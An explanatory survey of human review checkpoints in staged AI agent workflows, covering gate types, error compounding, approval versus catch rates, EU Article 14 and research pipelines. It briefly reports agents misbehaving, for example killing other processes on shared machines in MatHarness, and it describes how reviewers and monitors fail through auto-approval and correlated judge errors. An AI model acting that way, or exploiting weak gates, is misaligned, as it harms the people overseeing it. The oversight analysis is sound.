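# Human review checkpoints in multi-stage AI agent workflows

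## How a staged agent workflow runs and what a review checkpoint does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, code and web search. Given a research question, an agent may search the literature, write and run a program, and produce a finished report without anyone looking at the work in between. Developers usually divide such long workflows into stages, each of which takes a defined input and produces a defined output. An artefact is any output of a stage that a reviewer can inspect, such as a plan, a piece of code, a table of results or a draft. A review checkpoint is a point between two stages where the work must pass review by a person or an automated check before the next stage begins. People who build and study agents disagree about how many checkpoints a workflow needs and which of them need a person.

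Some developers write down exactly what a stage must deliver. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research pipeline of 23 stages, each with a written contract that lists the fields it must receive, the fields it must deliver and the conditions for accepting them. One condition requires at least two falsifiable hypotheses. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) uses four stages (ideation, experiments, writing and review). For the first three, a short guideline specifies what the agent must hand over but leaves the research itself open.

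### One small research job

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research* (Seto, 2026) describes a job small enough to follow from start to finish. Seto studied Superfund sites, the heavily contaminated places that the US government lists for clean-up. The goal was to find the sites where the government names certain nitrogen-containing industrial chemicals as a human health concern, and to find which of those chemicals occur together.

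Seto wrote the plan, which consisted of a target list of chemicals and a series of analyses to run on a file exported from the Environmental Protection Agency's database. The agent, a Claude model with access to that file, turned the plan into code. At first it returned only counts of sites, so Seto asked for a script in R, a programming language for statistics, to check and reproduce them. Seto found that the script covered only four north-western states, although Seto wanted the whole country as well, and that the agent had used its own broad reading of "nitrogenous organic chemicals" instead of the target list. Seto edited the script to select chemicals by 15 registry numbers, the codes that identify a substance under any name, and ran it outside the agent's session. The artefact of this stage was a table of 181 sites nationwide, nine of them in the north-west.

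In the next stage, the agent had to group the sites by the mixture of chemicals at each. The exported data had one row for every combination of site, chemical and medium, so a site with benzidine in both soil and groundwater filled two rows. The agent treated each row as a separate site, drew its summary figures and finished. Seto noticed that the number of grouped sites did not add up to 181 and told the agent to rebuild the data with one row per site and one yes-or-no column per chemical. The groups then added up to 181, with three mixtures accounting for 139 of the sites. The corrected chart went into the draft, the last artefact of the job.

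A fault in the same project's interactive map was easier to notice because the agent's code used outdated settings and would not run. A fault like that stops the work by itself. The grouping fault produced clean figures and a confident summary, and the only sign of it was a number that differed from an earlier one. A program could have compared the two numbers, but only if someone had thought to ask for it, and working out why they differed took a person who knew how the database arranged its rows. Seto's account covers one project, which Seto ran, so it can list only the faults that Seto found.

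Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *pAI-Econ-claude*, a workflow for building economic theory, point out that some faults are not visible in a finished paper. For example, a model may come from the wrong family, or a derivation may assume without saying so that a quantity is positive, and both can still look sound. A reviewer can see such faults only while the choice is being made, when the rejected options and unproved steps are still available to examine.

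### Kinds of gate

A gate is a check that work must pass before the next stage starts. Seto did this check in the Superfund job, but a program or another model can also do it.

A program can check work against a fixed rule. In the pipeline of Liu and colleagues, for example, a program compares the numbers in the draft with a register of every number the experiments produced. A model judge, a language model that grades or reviews another model's work, can handle questions that no simple rule covers. Zhu and colleagues use nine gates of this kind, each with its own checklist, and they explain that a pass means only that the gate did not find the failure it checks for, not that the work is correct. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) suggest fixed rules for permissions and spending limits, trained classifiers for risks such as leaks of sensitive data, and language models,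 which cost more, run slower and give less predictable answers, for novel or ambiguous cases.

Gates also differ in what the reviewer sees. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve a single action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for the coding agent Claude Code describes a manual mode in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In recent versions, interactive sessions start by default in another mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the person. *NORA* (2026), a research agent for spatial data science, also needs a person's explicit approval before it falls back on synthetic data.

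In plan review, a person approves, changes or rejects what an agent proposes to do before the agent does it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan but normally does not edit the source code until the person approves. The person can rewrite the plan in a text editor or send the agent back to keep planning. Review of a finished artefact comes later, when there is a script or a table to read.

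These checks expose different faults. Running an R script on a local file is harmless, so a reviewer who saw only a permission prompt for Seto's grouping analysis would have had no reason to reject it. A plan that read "group the sites by chemical mixture" would also have looked fine. The mistake was visible only in the output. Luo and Leon-Garcia make the same distinction more generally, noting that a run can stay entirely within its permissions and still fail at its task.

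Finally, checkpoints differ in whether they can stop the workflow. A hard stop blocks it when a check fails, while other gates only warn. Liu and colleagues use both. Their pipeline rejects the document if a number in the abstract or results section has no match in the register, but it replaces an unmatched number elsewhere with a visible placeholder and continues. Zhu and colleagues put one unconditional hard stop on a modelling choice. Their workflow does not continue until the researcher has chosen the equilibrium concept, which determines what counts as a stable outcome in the model and therefore what every later proposition means.

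### Approve, edit, reject, escalate

LangChain is a framework for building agents, and its documentation page *human in the loop* describes how a run pauses for review. When the agent proposes an action, the framework checks it against a policy that lists which actions need review. If the action matches, the framework halts the run, saves its state so that it can resume later from the same place, and waits for an answer.

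A reviewer can approve an action, which lets it run as proposed, or edit it before it runs. LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a heavily altered action can lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and carry out the action more than once. The reviewer can also reject the action and give a reason, which the agent can use in its next attempt.

Escalation means that an automated gate hands a decision to a person. Luo and Leon-Garcia's gate can allow an action, block it, allow it after removing or altering some of its content, or escalate it. In Zhu and colleagues' workflow, every negative verdict from a gate goes to the researcher, who can send the work back to an earlier stage, override the verdict with a recorded reason, edit the artefact or end the run.

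### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job has k stages and each stage introduces an error with probability e. After each stage stands a gate with catch rate c, the share of faulty items that it stops, and someone puts right whatever it stops. An error gets through a stage only if the stage goes wrong and the gate misses it, which has probability e(1 − c). The stage hands on sound work with probability 1 − e(1 − c), and all k stages do so with that probability raised to the power k. The chance that at least one error survives to the end is therefore

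1 − (1 − e(1 − c))^k

With ten stages and a 5% chance of error at each, the chance that at least one error remains at the end is 40% without gates, 22% with gates that catch half the errors, and 5% with gates that catch nine in ten. Without gates, the formula reduces to the usual one for long tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 99% of its steps right but completes only 36.6% of hundred-step jobs.

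Since e and 1 − c appear only as a product, halving the agent's error rate has the same effect as halving the share of errors that the gates miss. The number of stages with gates also matters a great deal when all stages are alike. Three excellent gates (c = 90%) spread over the ten stages leave a 31% chance of a surviving error, which is worse than ten mediocre gates. Anyone who wants only a few checkpoints has to argue that a few stages carry most of the risk or damage.

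The formula assumes errors are independent, so it is of little use when two gates miss the same errors. If a second gate with a 50% catch rate is added after every stage and the two gates miss errors independently of each other, the pair catches 75% and the chance of a surviving error falls from 22% to 12%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 22%.

Model judges fall well towards the bad end of that range. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families label 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people each had already labelled. The average correlation r between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, which here is about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, but fewer than one such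 item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports about 3.5 independent votes for a panel of ten, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Neither experiment tested gates inside an agent workflow, so the exact figures may not apply there.

Independence also fails when a later stage builds on an early mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an error such as a missing filter or a wrong column enters an intermediate table, and later steps reuse the table as if it were correct, so their outputs agree with one another but are all wrong. A reviewer at a late gate who compares a chart with its source table will find that they match. The catch rate for an early error can therefore be much lower at a late gate than at the gate right after the stage where it arose.

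Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced this pattern through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them. Agents often replanned or retried when they ran into trouble, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked its labels. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover on their own.

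Agents sometimes correct their earlier mistakes, which has the opposite effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes that models may do this, and that their accuracy varies from step to step. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen3-8B, later recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps. Larger models may do better. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not an established law. In their reading, long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, with few outcomes in between. The 40% is therefore best used as a reference point for comparing arrangements of gates.

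### Why an approval rate does not reveal a catch rate

The formula depends on c, which is hard to observe. A workflow records the approval rate without extra effort, but that is the share of all items, sound and faulty together, that a reviewer approves. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are faulty, and that two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of the sound requests (a false alarm rate of 5%).

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
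|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests rejected, of 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Sound requests rejected, of 990 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Requests approved, of 1,000 | about 942 | about 949 |
| Approval rate | 94% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |

A manager who saw only the approval rates would think A and B were equally good. In the ten-stage job above, A's catch rate would leave about a 10% chance of a surviving error, and B's would leave about 37%. The approval rate barely reflects this difference because faults are rare. When 1% of requests are faulty, catching every fault instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, and a small change in false alarms can easily outweigh that.

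Measured approval rates are very high in practice, which can result from a careful reviewer checking a good agent or from a reviewer who has stopped reading. In an extreme case, Luo and Leon-Garcia used a script to approve every request at the human checkpoints so that their demonstration runs could finish unattended, and the audit trail recorded the approvals. A checkpoint run this way approves 100% of requests and catches no faults. Measuring the share of faults a reviewer catches requires knowing which items were faulty, either by planting known faults among the requests or by rechecking a sample of what the reviewer passed.

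### Four views

Some people think a person should approve every consequential step, because any of them may do harm or introduce an error that later stages reuse. Others would concentrate human review on a few decisive points, where a wrong choice shapes most of what follows and is hardest to undo. Advocates of automation would let programs and model judges replace most approvals, arguing that a person who faces hundreds of similar requests soon stops reading them. A fourth group would reserve certain judgements for people, such as which question is worth asking, because these rest on knowledge that nobody can fully write down as a rule. The four groups disagree about how many faults human reviewers catch, what automated gates miss, whether agents will remain weak in judgement, and whether people who spend years approving agents' work keep the skill to judge it.

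## The case for having a person approve every consequential step

People who hold this view start from actions that nobody can undo. When a chatbot misreads a request, the user can ignore the poor answer, but an agent works on real files and accounts. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* that an agent that misreads a request can open files the user never exposed, use up an allowance the user cannot replenish, or delete work the user cannot recover.

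Only review beforehand can prevent the harm from such actions. Seto could rebuild the table of Superfund sites after noticing that the totals were wrong, but nobody can take back an email that a client has read. A correction before the action takes a minute or two of someone's time.

Someone also has to answer for the result. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Satya Nadella (2026), chief executive of the model provider Microsoft, argues that organisations remain responsible for what a model does on their behalf, whatever assurances its provider gives. Responsibility is easier to assign to a person who approved an action, and could have refused, than to one who read about it in a log afterwards. This holds only if the approver had the time and information to judge; otherwise, the approval does little more than determine who is blamed.

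### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

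- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

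Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 comes closest in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Supporters of step-by-step approval can cite the rule as a precedent, but for other high-risk systems Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An approval gate is one way to give them that ability.

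The mention of automation bias shows that the lawmakers knew an overseer might approve things without checking them properly. To address this, Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency. It does not set a share of errors they must catch or require anyone to measure what share they do catch.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards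 on how to comply. Even after the duties apply, many agents will fall outside Article 14, which would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that writes R scripts for an environmental health study.

### The power to stop an agent

Microsoft has taken a similar position on its own models in the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft that Microsoft AI released for public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The trade publication THE Journal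 reported the same month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well a model trained on it would comply.

Nadella's essay, which followed in October, is about the systems around a model. Companies already establish the identity of employees with access to important systems, limit their privileges, log their activity and contain the damage if they make mistakes or are compromised. Nadella would treat models the same way and keep the controls outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. Nadella also doubts that models can do all the monitoring, because having one opaque model supervise another doesn't help people understand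 either one.

Nadella and Article 14 both support a power to stop the agent, but neither calls for a person to approve every consequential step. How useful that power is depends on the speed of the action. A person who notices a fault an hour into a six-hour data-processing run can still save most of the work. Deleting a database can take less than a second, which is too fast for a person to stop once it has started. For fast actions that nobody can reverse, a person can use the power to stop only if the agent has to wait for approval before it acts.

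### When an agent should ask

An agent needs some rule for deciding which steps to bring to a person. One version has three conditions:

ask a person if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > B

Here p is the agent's estimate of the chance that the action will succeed, τ is a threshold and B is a budget. The agent asks a person if any of the conditions holds.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, suggests a threshold of 0.9 for medical tasks and 0.5 for summarising. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold from two costs. Suppose that asking costs a in the person's time and that an error costs w. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)w. Asking is cheaper when (1 − p)w is greater than a, which gives

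τ = 1 − a/w

By this formula, a threshold of 0.5 suits a task where an error is twice as bad as a question, and 0.9 suits one where it is ten times as bad. Ten times seems low for medicine, where a question may take a doctor a few minutes and an error may injure a patient.

*Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, requires human confirmation for irreversible actions even when they seem to comply with every rule. The agent must also hand the decision to a person when a rule forbids the action outright or when the agent is unsure whether the action is permissible. Ma and colleagues recommend a hard spending limit instead of a budget alert, because an alert reports money that the agent has already spent.

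The table applies the rule to three actions. Asking costs one unit, and the error costs are only illustrative. All three actions use little of the budget, so the budget condition never applies.

| Action | Cost of an error | Threshold τ | Irreversible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft | 2 | 0.5 | No, if the earlier version survives | Goes ahead unless the agent expects to fail more often than not |
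| Email a client | 20 | 0.95 | Arguable | Depends on the agent's estimate |
| Delete a database | 10,000 | 0.9999 | Yes, without a backup | Always asks |

The email is the difficult case because the sender cannot recall it, but a second email often repairs the damage. A company that counts emails as irreversible will review every one before it goes out. Otherwise, whether the agent asks depends on p, its own estimate of the chance of success. Suppose the true chance is 0.90 and the agent estimates 0.97. That is above the threshold, so the agent sends the email without asking, at an expected cost of two units instead of one for asking. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. A person will soon notice an agent that underestimates itself, because it asks needlessly. Overconfidence is harder to detect because the agent doesn't ask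 when it should.

Nobody can check the agent's estimate against the threshold for the database, which is so close to 1 that the check would take a record of many thousands of similar deletions. The irreversibility condition avoids this problem, provided that something other than the agent decides which actions are irreversible. An agent that wrongly determines that a backup exists could classify the deletion as reversible and go ahead. A fixed list of actions that need review, like the policy in LangChain's framework, does not depend on the agent's assessment, but it is cruder. It will treat a scratch database like the live one unless someone has added a rule to distinguish them.

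### What users of one agent objected to

Ma and colleagues studied how people feel about such requests from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned the agent by its current or earlier names, and used a language model to pick out first-person accounts. GPT-5 mini then labelled each account with the value at stake (such as autonomy or transparency), the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met, and any outcome the user reported. This left 73,093 posts for the main analysis.

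Posts were more negative about the effort of supervision than about approval itself. In posts about approval gates and other points where a user steps in, the value at stake was met 67.7% of the time, compared with 54.6% across all posts. The rate was 29.4% among the 1,914 posts whose main outcome was the work of watching and managing the agent.

The researchers read a sample of the posts to find out why. Users were content with checks that came before or after a run. One user, who had the agent send messages to outsiders, kept a single standing rule, "nothing sends without a human", and did not otherwise intervene. Requests during a run annoyed users who had already given the approval or could not answer where the request appeared. One person asked how to stop a Mac Mini from requesting permission for things they had just told it to do, and took the repeated requests as a sign of a faulty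 setup. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step by hand.

Ma and colleagues recommend that an approval persist within the scope the user gave it, and that approval requests reach users through the channel they already use to talk to the agent. The first recommendation is safe only if the scope is narrow. If a user has once approved "delete temporary files", an agent that later misjudges which files are temporary already has permission to delete them.

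The evidence for this contrast is thinner than the size of the dataset suggests. For the group of values that includes transparency and human control, the close reading covered 40 excerpts, all labelled by one researcher. The users were early adopters who chose to post, and some may have posted many times. Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts, but they saw those labels while judging the posts. The study also recorded what users liked, so it doesn't show whether the checks they welcomed or found irritating prevented serious mistakes.

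### When there are too many requests

Critics of this view object mainly to the number of requests. People who have to approve many similar requests become less attentive, a problem known as approval fatigue. Each pause then still takes time but offers little protection, and the approver remains responsible for whatever goes wrong. Some people will also look for a way to switch the requests off, as the owner of the Mac Mini did.

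Supporters reply that this is a reason to send fewer and better requests and to save them for irreversible actions. The threshold formula supports them once it accounts for the approver's mistakes. The original version counts only the person's time against asking and assumes the person always decides correctly. If the approver catches a share c of faults, asking prevents only that share of the expected loss, and the threshold falls to 1 − a/(cw). With an approver who catches one fault in ten, the threshold for emailing a client drops from 0.95 to 0.5, so most of those requests are no longer worth making. The threshold for deleting the database drops only from 0.9999 to 0.999, because the possible loss is so large that even a poor approver is worth consulting. An approver who sees two requests a day will probably catch more than one fault in ten.

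A better request also gives the approver more information. In *Think Before You Act*, the agent must describe the intended action, name the rule that triggered the request and explain why it thinks the action is or is not permissible. This explanation is the weakest of the three, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will confidently justify its mistake. Nadella wants evidence that people can read and that does not depend on the model's own account. For the database, an ordinary program could list the tables to be deleted and give the date of the last backup.

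Requiring approval only for irreversible actions misses many serious errors in research work, because they are reversible when they happen. The script that miscounted the Superfund sites would not have gone to a person for approval under any of the three conditions. The irreversible step in that project was publication, and an approver who saw the work only then would have seen a chart with no visible sign of the miscount.

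## The case for human review at a few decisive points

Some of an agent's choices are easy to reverse at first but shape everything that follows. A researcher can easily change a research question on the first day, but changing it once the paper is written means starting again, because every experiment was done to answer it. People who favour a few decisive checkpoints would place them where later stages depend most on the outcome, usually at the research question, the study design and the final claims, and leave the stages in between to the agent.

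In *Agon*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that expert attention is scarce. They describe a research system that ran thousands of rounds of proposing, coding and auditing in more than ten scientific fields over three months, with no person writing any code. Nobody could read that much work closely. They propose that people choose the questions, set the standards that critic agents apply, settle what the agents cannot, and keep the power to block any artefact.

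The formula for accumulating errors shows when a few checkpoints can work. With ten equally risky stages, three excellent gates still left a 31% chance of a surviving error. Suppose instead that three stages go wrong 15% of the time and the other seven only 1% of the time. Without gates, the chance of a surviving error is about 43%. Gates that catch nine in ten errors at the three risky stages cut it to 11%, while the same gates at three of the safe stages leave it at 41%. A few checkpoints can therefore remove most of the risk, but only if someone knows which stages are risky.

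### The pipeline and its seven modes

The most direct test of this view comes from AutoResearchClaw, the research pipeline of Liu and colleagues. Its 23 stages fall into eight groups.

| Group | Stages | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 1–2 | Set a goal and break the problem into sub-questions |
| Literature | 3–6 | Plan a search, collect papers, screen them and extract findings |
| Synthesis | 7–8 | Look for gaps and propose two to four hypotheses |
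| Design | 9–11 | Plan the experiment, write the code and estimate the time it needs |
| Execution | 12–13 | Run the experiment and repair it |
| Analysis | 14–15 | Interpret the results and decide what to do next |
| Writing | 16–19 | Outline, draft, review and revise the paper |
| Finalisation | 20–23 | Check quality, store lessons, export the paper and verify citations |

Liu and colleagues settled on 23 stages by trial and error. In a version with 12 stages, single model calls had to do too much, and poor intermediate work built up in later stages. With more than 30, the agents spent too much effort rebuilding context at each step. At stage 15, the agents can continue to the paper, refine the experiment and run it again, or go back and propose new hypotheses.

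A researcher can choose from seven modes. Full automation involves no one. A three-gate mode stops at literature screening, experiment design and the final quality check. CoPilot, the mode Liu and colleagues favour, adds hypothesis generation, result analysis and the paper draft, for a total of six points. Two modes stop more often, one at the boundaries of the eight groups and the other at every stage. The last two split CoPilot's six points, with one covering screening, hypotheses and design, and the other covering analysis, the draft and the quality check.

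### Letting the system choose when to ask

CoPilot also uses SmartPause to find further decisive points while the pipeline runs. SmartPause estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses for the researcher's input when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the pipeline pauses more at stages where the researcher often overrides the system and not at all where the researcher nearly always approves.

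This scheme learns from approvals, which do not show whether the reviewer read the work, so a researcher who approves everything at the analysis stage will train SmartPause to stop pausing there. An overconfident agent will not trigger a pause either. Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately from the six fixed points.

A written list of triggers avoids the first problem. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) describes a biology research system with a mode that pauses when findings contradict each other, when the same evidence supports competing conclusions, when next steps are incompatible, or when the agent is about to start a complex analysis the user did not request. These are sensible points for expert review. But a model still has to detect the contradiction, and Weidener and colleagues tested only the system's data analysis, so there is no evidence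 on how often it pauses at the right moment.

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to check in with the developer, much as SmartPause does. A small statistical model scores each proposed change on 13 features, including its size, how much other code it could affect, earlier approvals and denials, and the language model's own confidence. In a test with 11 file changes, a language model acting as judge decided that a cautious developer would want to see four of them. Hedwig checked in on all four and two others. Claude Code, working from written instructions, checked in on only two of the four, although the instructions covered the two it missed. The judge decided that a permissive developer would need no check-ins, but Hedwig made four and Claude Code made none. Shukla and colleagues invented both developers' histories, and no real developer took part,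 so the test shows only that the mechanism responds to past decisions.

### Results on ten topics

Liu and colleagues ran all seven modes on the same ten machine-learning topics, from the initial idea to a finished paper. Each paper received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance. The published accept rate covers only valid runs, so the last column gives the rate recomputed over all ten topics.

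| Mode | Stages with guidance | Valid runs | Mean quality | Accept rate | Accepted, of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None | 8/10 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Three gates | 5, 9, 20 | 10/10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Six targeted points (CoPilot) | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 8/10 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | 8 stages | 7/10 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | All 23 | 10/10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
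| Early only | 5, 8, 9 | 8/10 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only | 14, 17, 20 | 6/10 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

Human review at six targeted points (CoPilot) produced the best papers by a wide margin. Its lead shrinks when invalid runs are scored as zero. CoPilot then averages 5.8, compared with 5.2 for review at every stage and 5.0 for review at three gates.

Early and late guidance fixed different problems. Early guidance made studies feasible. For a study of ensemble methods, which combine several models, the agents had planned an experiment with 240 combinations of conditions. The guidance cut this to 60, which fit the computing budget, and specified suitable statistical tests. But early guidance alone rarely produced a good paper, because the agents could still overstate the results of a sound experiment.

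Late guidance corrected claims by making conclusions match the measurements and stating the limits of each study, and this mode produced some of the best individual papers. It could not help when an experiment had produced no data. Of the 13 invalid runs across all modes, 11 ended at the drafting stage, because the pipeline does not write a paper without usable measurements. The problems began earlier, with missing software, datasets that would not load, and designs too large for the budget.

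### How much the comparison can support

Ten topics are too few to establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that targeted guidance consistently beats both full automation and review at every stage. CoPilot, the targeted mode, produced seven acceptable papers, and the every-stage mode produced five. If the two modes were equally good and the runs independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 65% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The same test gives about 7% for CoPilot's seven papers against full automation's two. The difference in mean quality looks more impressive, but Liu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary when a mode runs twice on the same topic.

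Results probably vary a lot from run to run. The late-only mode is identical to full automation up to stage 14, yet it ended with two fewer valid runs. Late guidance can hardly have broken software at stage 12, so most of that difference is probably luck. The difference is as large as CoPilot's lead over the every-stage mode in accepted papers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues ran full automation three times on each of the ten topics and kept the best paper for each. Their mean quality was 5.62, higher than that of single runs with review at every stage, although only three of the ten papers reached the acceptance mark.

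The scoring is also unclear, because model judges grade the benchmark but Liu and colleagues do not describe the judge for finished papers. For the one topic they analyse in detail, a comparison of cross-validation methods, the scores of 4.0 and 8.0 came from the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20. If the other scores did too, the pipeline was grading its own work at a stage where CoPilot also supplied guidance. That can't fully explain CoPilot's lead, because three other modes supplied guidance at stage 20 and averaged only about 5.

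The every-stage result is the hardest to explain. That mode covers the same six points as CoPilot, with the same guidance at each, and adds 17 more approvals, so it should do at least as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise without adding information. This may be true of a system in which each approval adds text to the model's instructions. SmartPause may also have given CoPilot useful guidance at stages outside the six, or the gap may be due to chance.

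Approval fatigue cannot explain the result. Liu and colleagues scripted every intervention, so there was no live reviewer who could become less careful between stage 1 and stage 23. The comparison therefore doesn't test fatigue, which is the main reason to expect targeted review to win. It also doesn't test the main danger of targeted review, that a real expert at one of the six points might miss the problem the script was written to fix.

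Even the number of interventions is uncertain. The results table gives six for CoPilot and 23 for the every-stage mode, while the text gives 19 and 29. Pauses added by SmartPause and runs that returned to earlier stages might account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. If the text is right, CoPilot needed about two-thirds as many interventions as review at every stage, so it saved much less expert time than the table suggests.

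A separate comparison on 25 topics used a better scoring method. Two model reviewers independently graded every run, and human experts graded a subset. The runs stopped at the experiment and its analysis. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, compared with 0.596 for full automation, and most of the gain was in the analysis of results. Guidance at a few points probably helps, but this 9% improvement is much smaller than the 80% improvement in the scores for finished papers.

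The ten-topic data better support a more modest version of the view. Runs with three gates produced as many acceptable papers as runs with 23, at nearly the same average quality. Ten topics are too few to prove that the other 20 approvals were useless, but nothing in the results suggests that they helped.

### Two gates in economic research

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a pipeline for empirical economics with only two human checkpoints. Its agents audit a dataset, profile its variables, propose research questions, gather further data, estimate statistical models, write a paper and review it. Near the start, a researcher picks one of the proposed questions or asks for a new batch. At the end, the researcher decides whether the paper is credible and interesting enough to finalise.

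Zhu and Wang ran the pipeline 14 times on three datasets. When the agent that proposes questions could see the audit and profile of the data, two researchers judged 69 of its 79 questions feasible (87%). When it saw only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field, they judged 34 of 82 feasible (41%). The most common fault was that a question needed variables the dataset did not contain. Twelve of the 14 runs produced a complete paper with no human help beyond the two gates, and the other two stopped when a statistical model failed to converge. The average score the reviewing agent gave rose from 4.8 out of 10 for first drafts to 6.3 for final ones.

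These results provide little evidence about the effect of the gates themselves. An automatic audit produced the gain in feasible questions before any person chose a question, and Zhu and Wang did not run the pipeline without its gates for comparison. The reviewing agent is the same model as the writing agent with different instructions, so it may miss the writer's mistakes.

One detail does favour an early gate. Revision raised the average score by 2.1 points for clarity and 1.4 for the credibility of the causal argument, but by only 0.3 for novelty. If the reviewing agent's scores are right, later work cannot make up for a dull question, and a person who wants a more original paper has to intervene at the start.

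Much then depends on one decision. In Zhu and Wang's detailed example, the researcher chose to ask whether more education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women in China. Taken literally, this question can't be answered, because data on women alone cannot show a gap between women and men. The main analysis instead estimated how education relates to type of occupation. Three rounds of automated revision raised the resulting paper's score from 4.6 to 6.5.

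Choosing among questions that take little effort to test also carries a statistical risk. Someone who tests many of them and reports only the one with a significant result will often report a coincidence. The pipeline records the rejected questions, which helps others see how many there were, but Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this does not solve the problem.

### Sixteen interventions in one long project

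*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of every human intervention in a long research project. The agents spent about two weeks studying copper-zinc alloys, which industry uses as catalysts for making methanol. They investigated how molecules in the reaction change the amount of zinc at the metal's surface. The work took 13,679 tool calls and about 970 hours of GPU computing. People intervened 16 times, or about once every 850 tool calls.

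| Type of intervention | Number | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Initial objective | 1 | Set the research question |
| Technical correction | 3 | Assigned calculations to suitable hardware, stopped the agent from killing other processes on shared machines, fixed a job that kept restarting |
| Rule on method | 1 | Set a threshold for discarding physically implausible results |
| Change of goal | 2 | Widened the main thesis, split the work into two papers |
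| Approval at a fork | 9 | For example, selected a proposal, accepted calculations that had not fully converged, signed off the final claims |

Advocates of decisive checkpoints have in mind something like the approvals at forks, but not the technical corrections or the rule on method. No list of decisive points drawn up in advance would have included the restart behaviour of a simulation job. The threshold alone removed eight results from the analysis. Fei and colleagues reply that they turned each of these fixes into a written skill for the agents and that none of the problems came back, so only the strategic decisions would continue to need human attention. That is a forecast from a single project, and a second would bring new kinds of technical fault.

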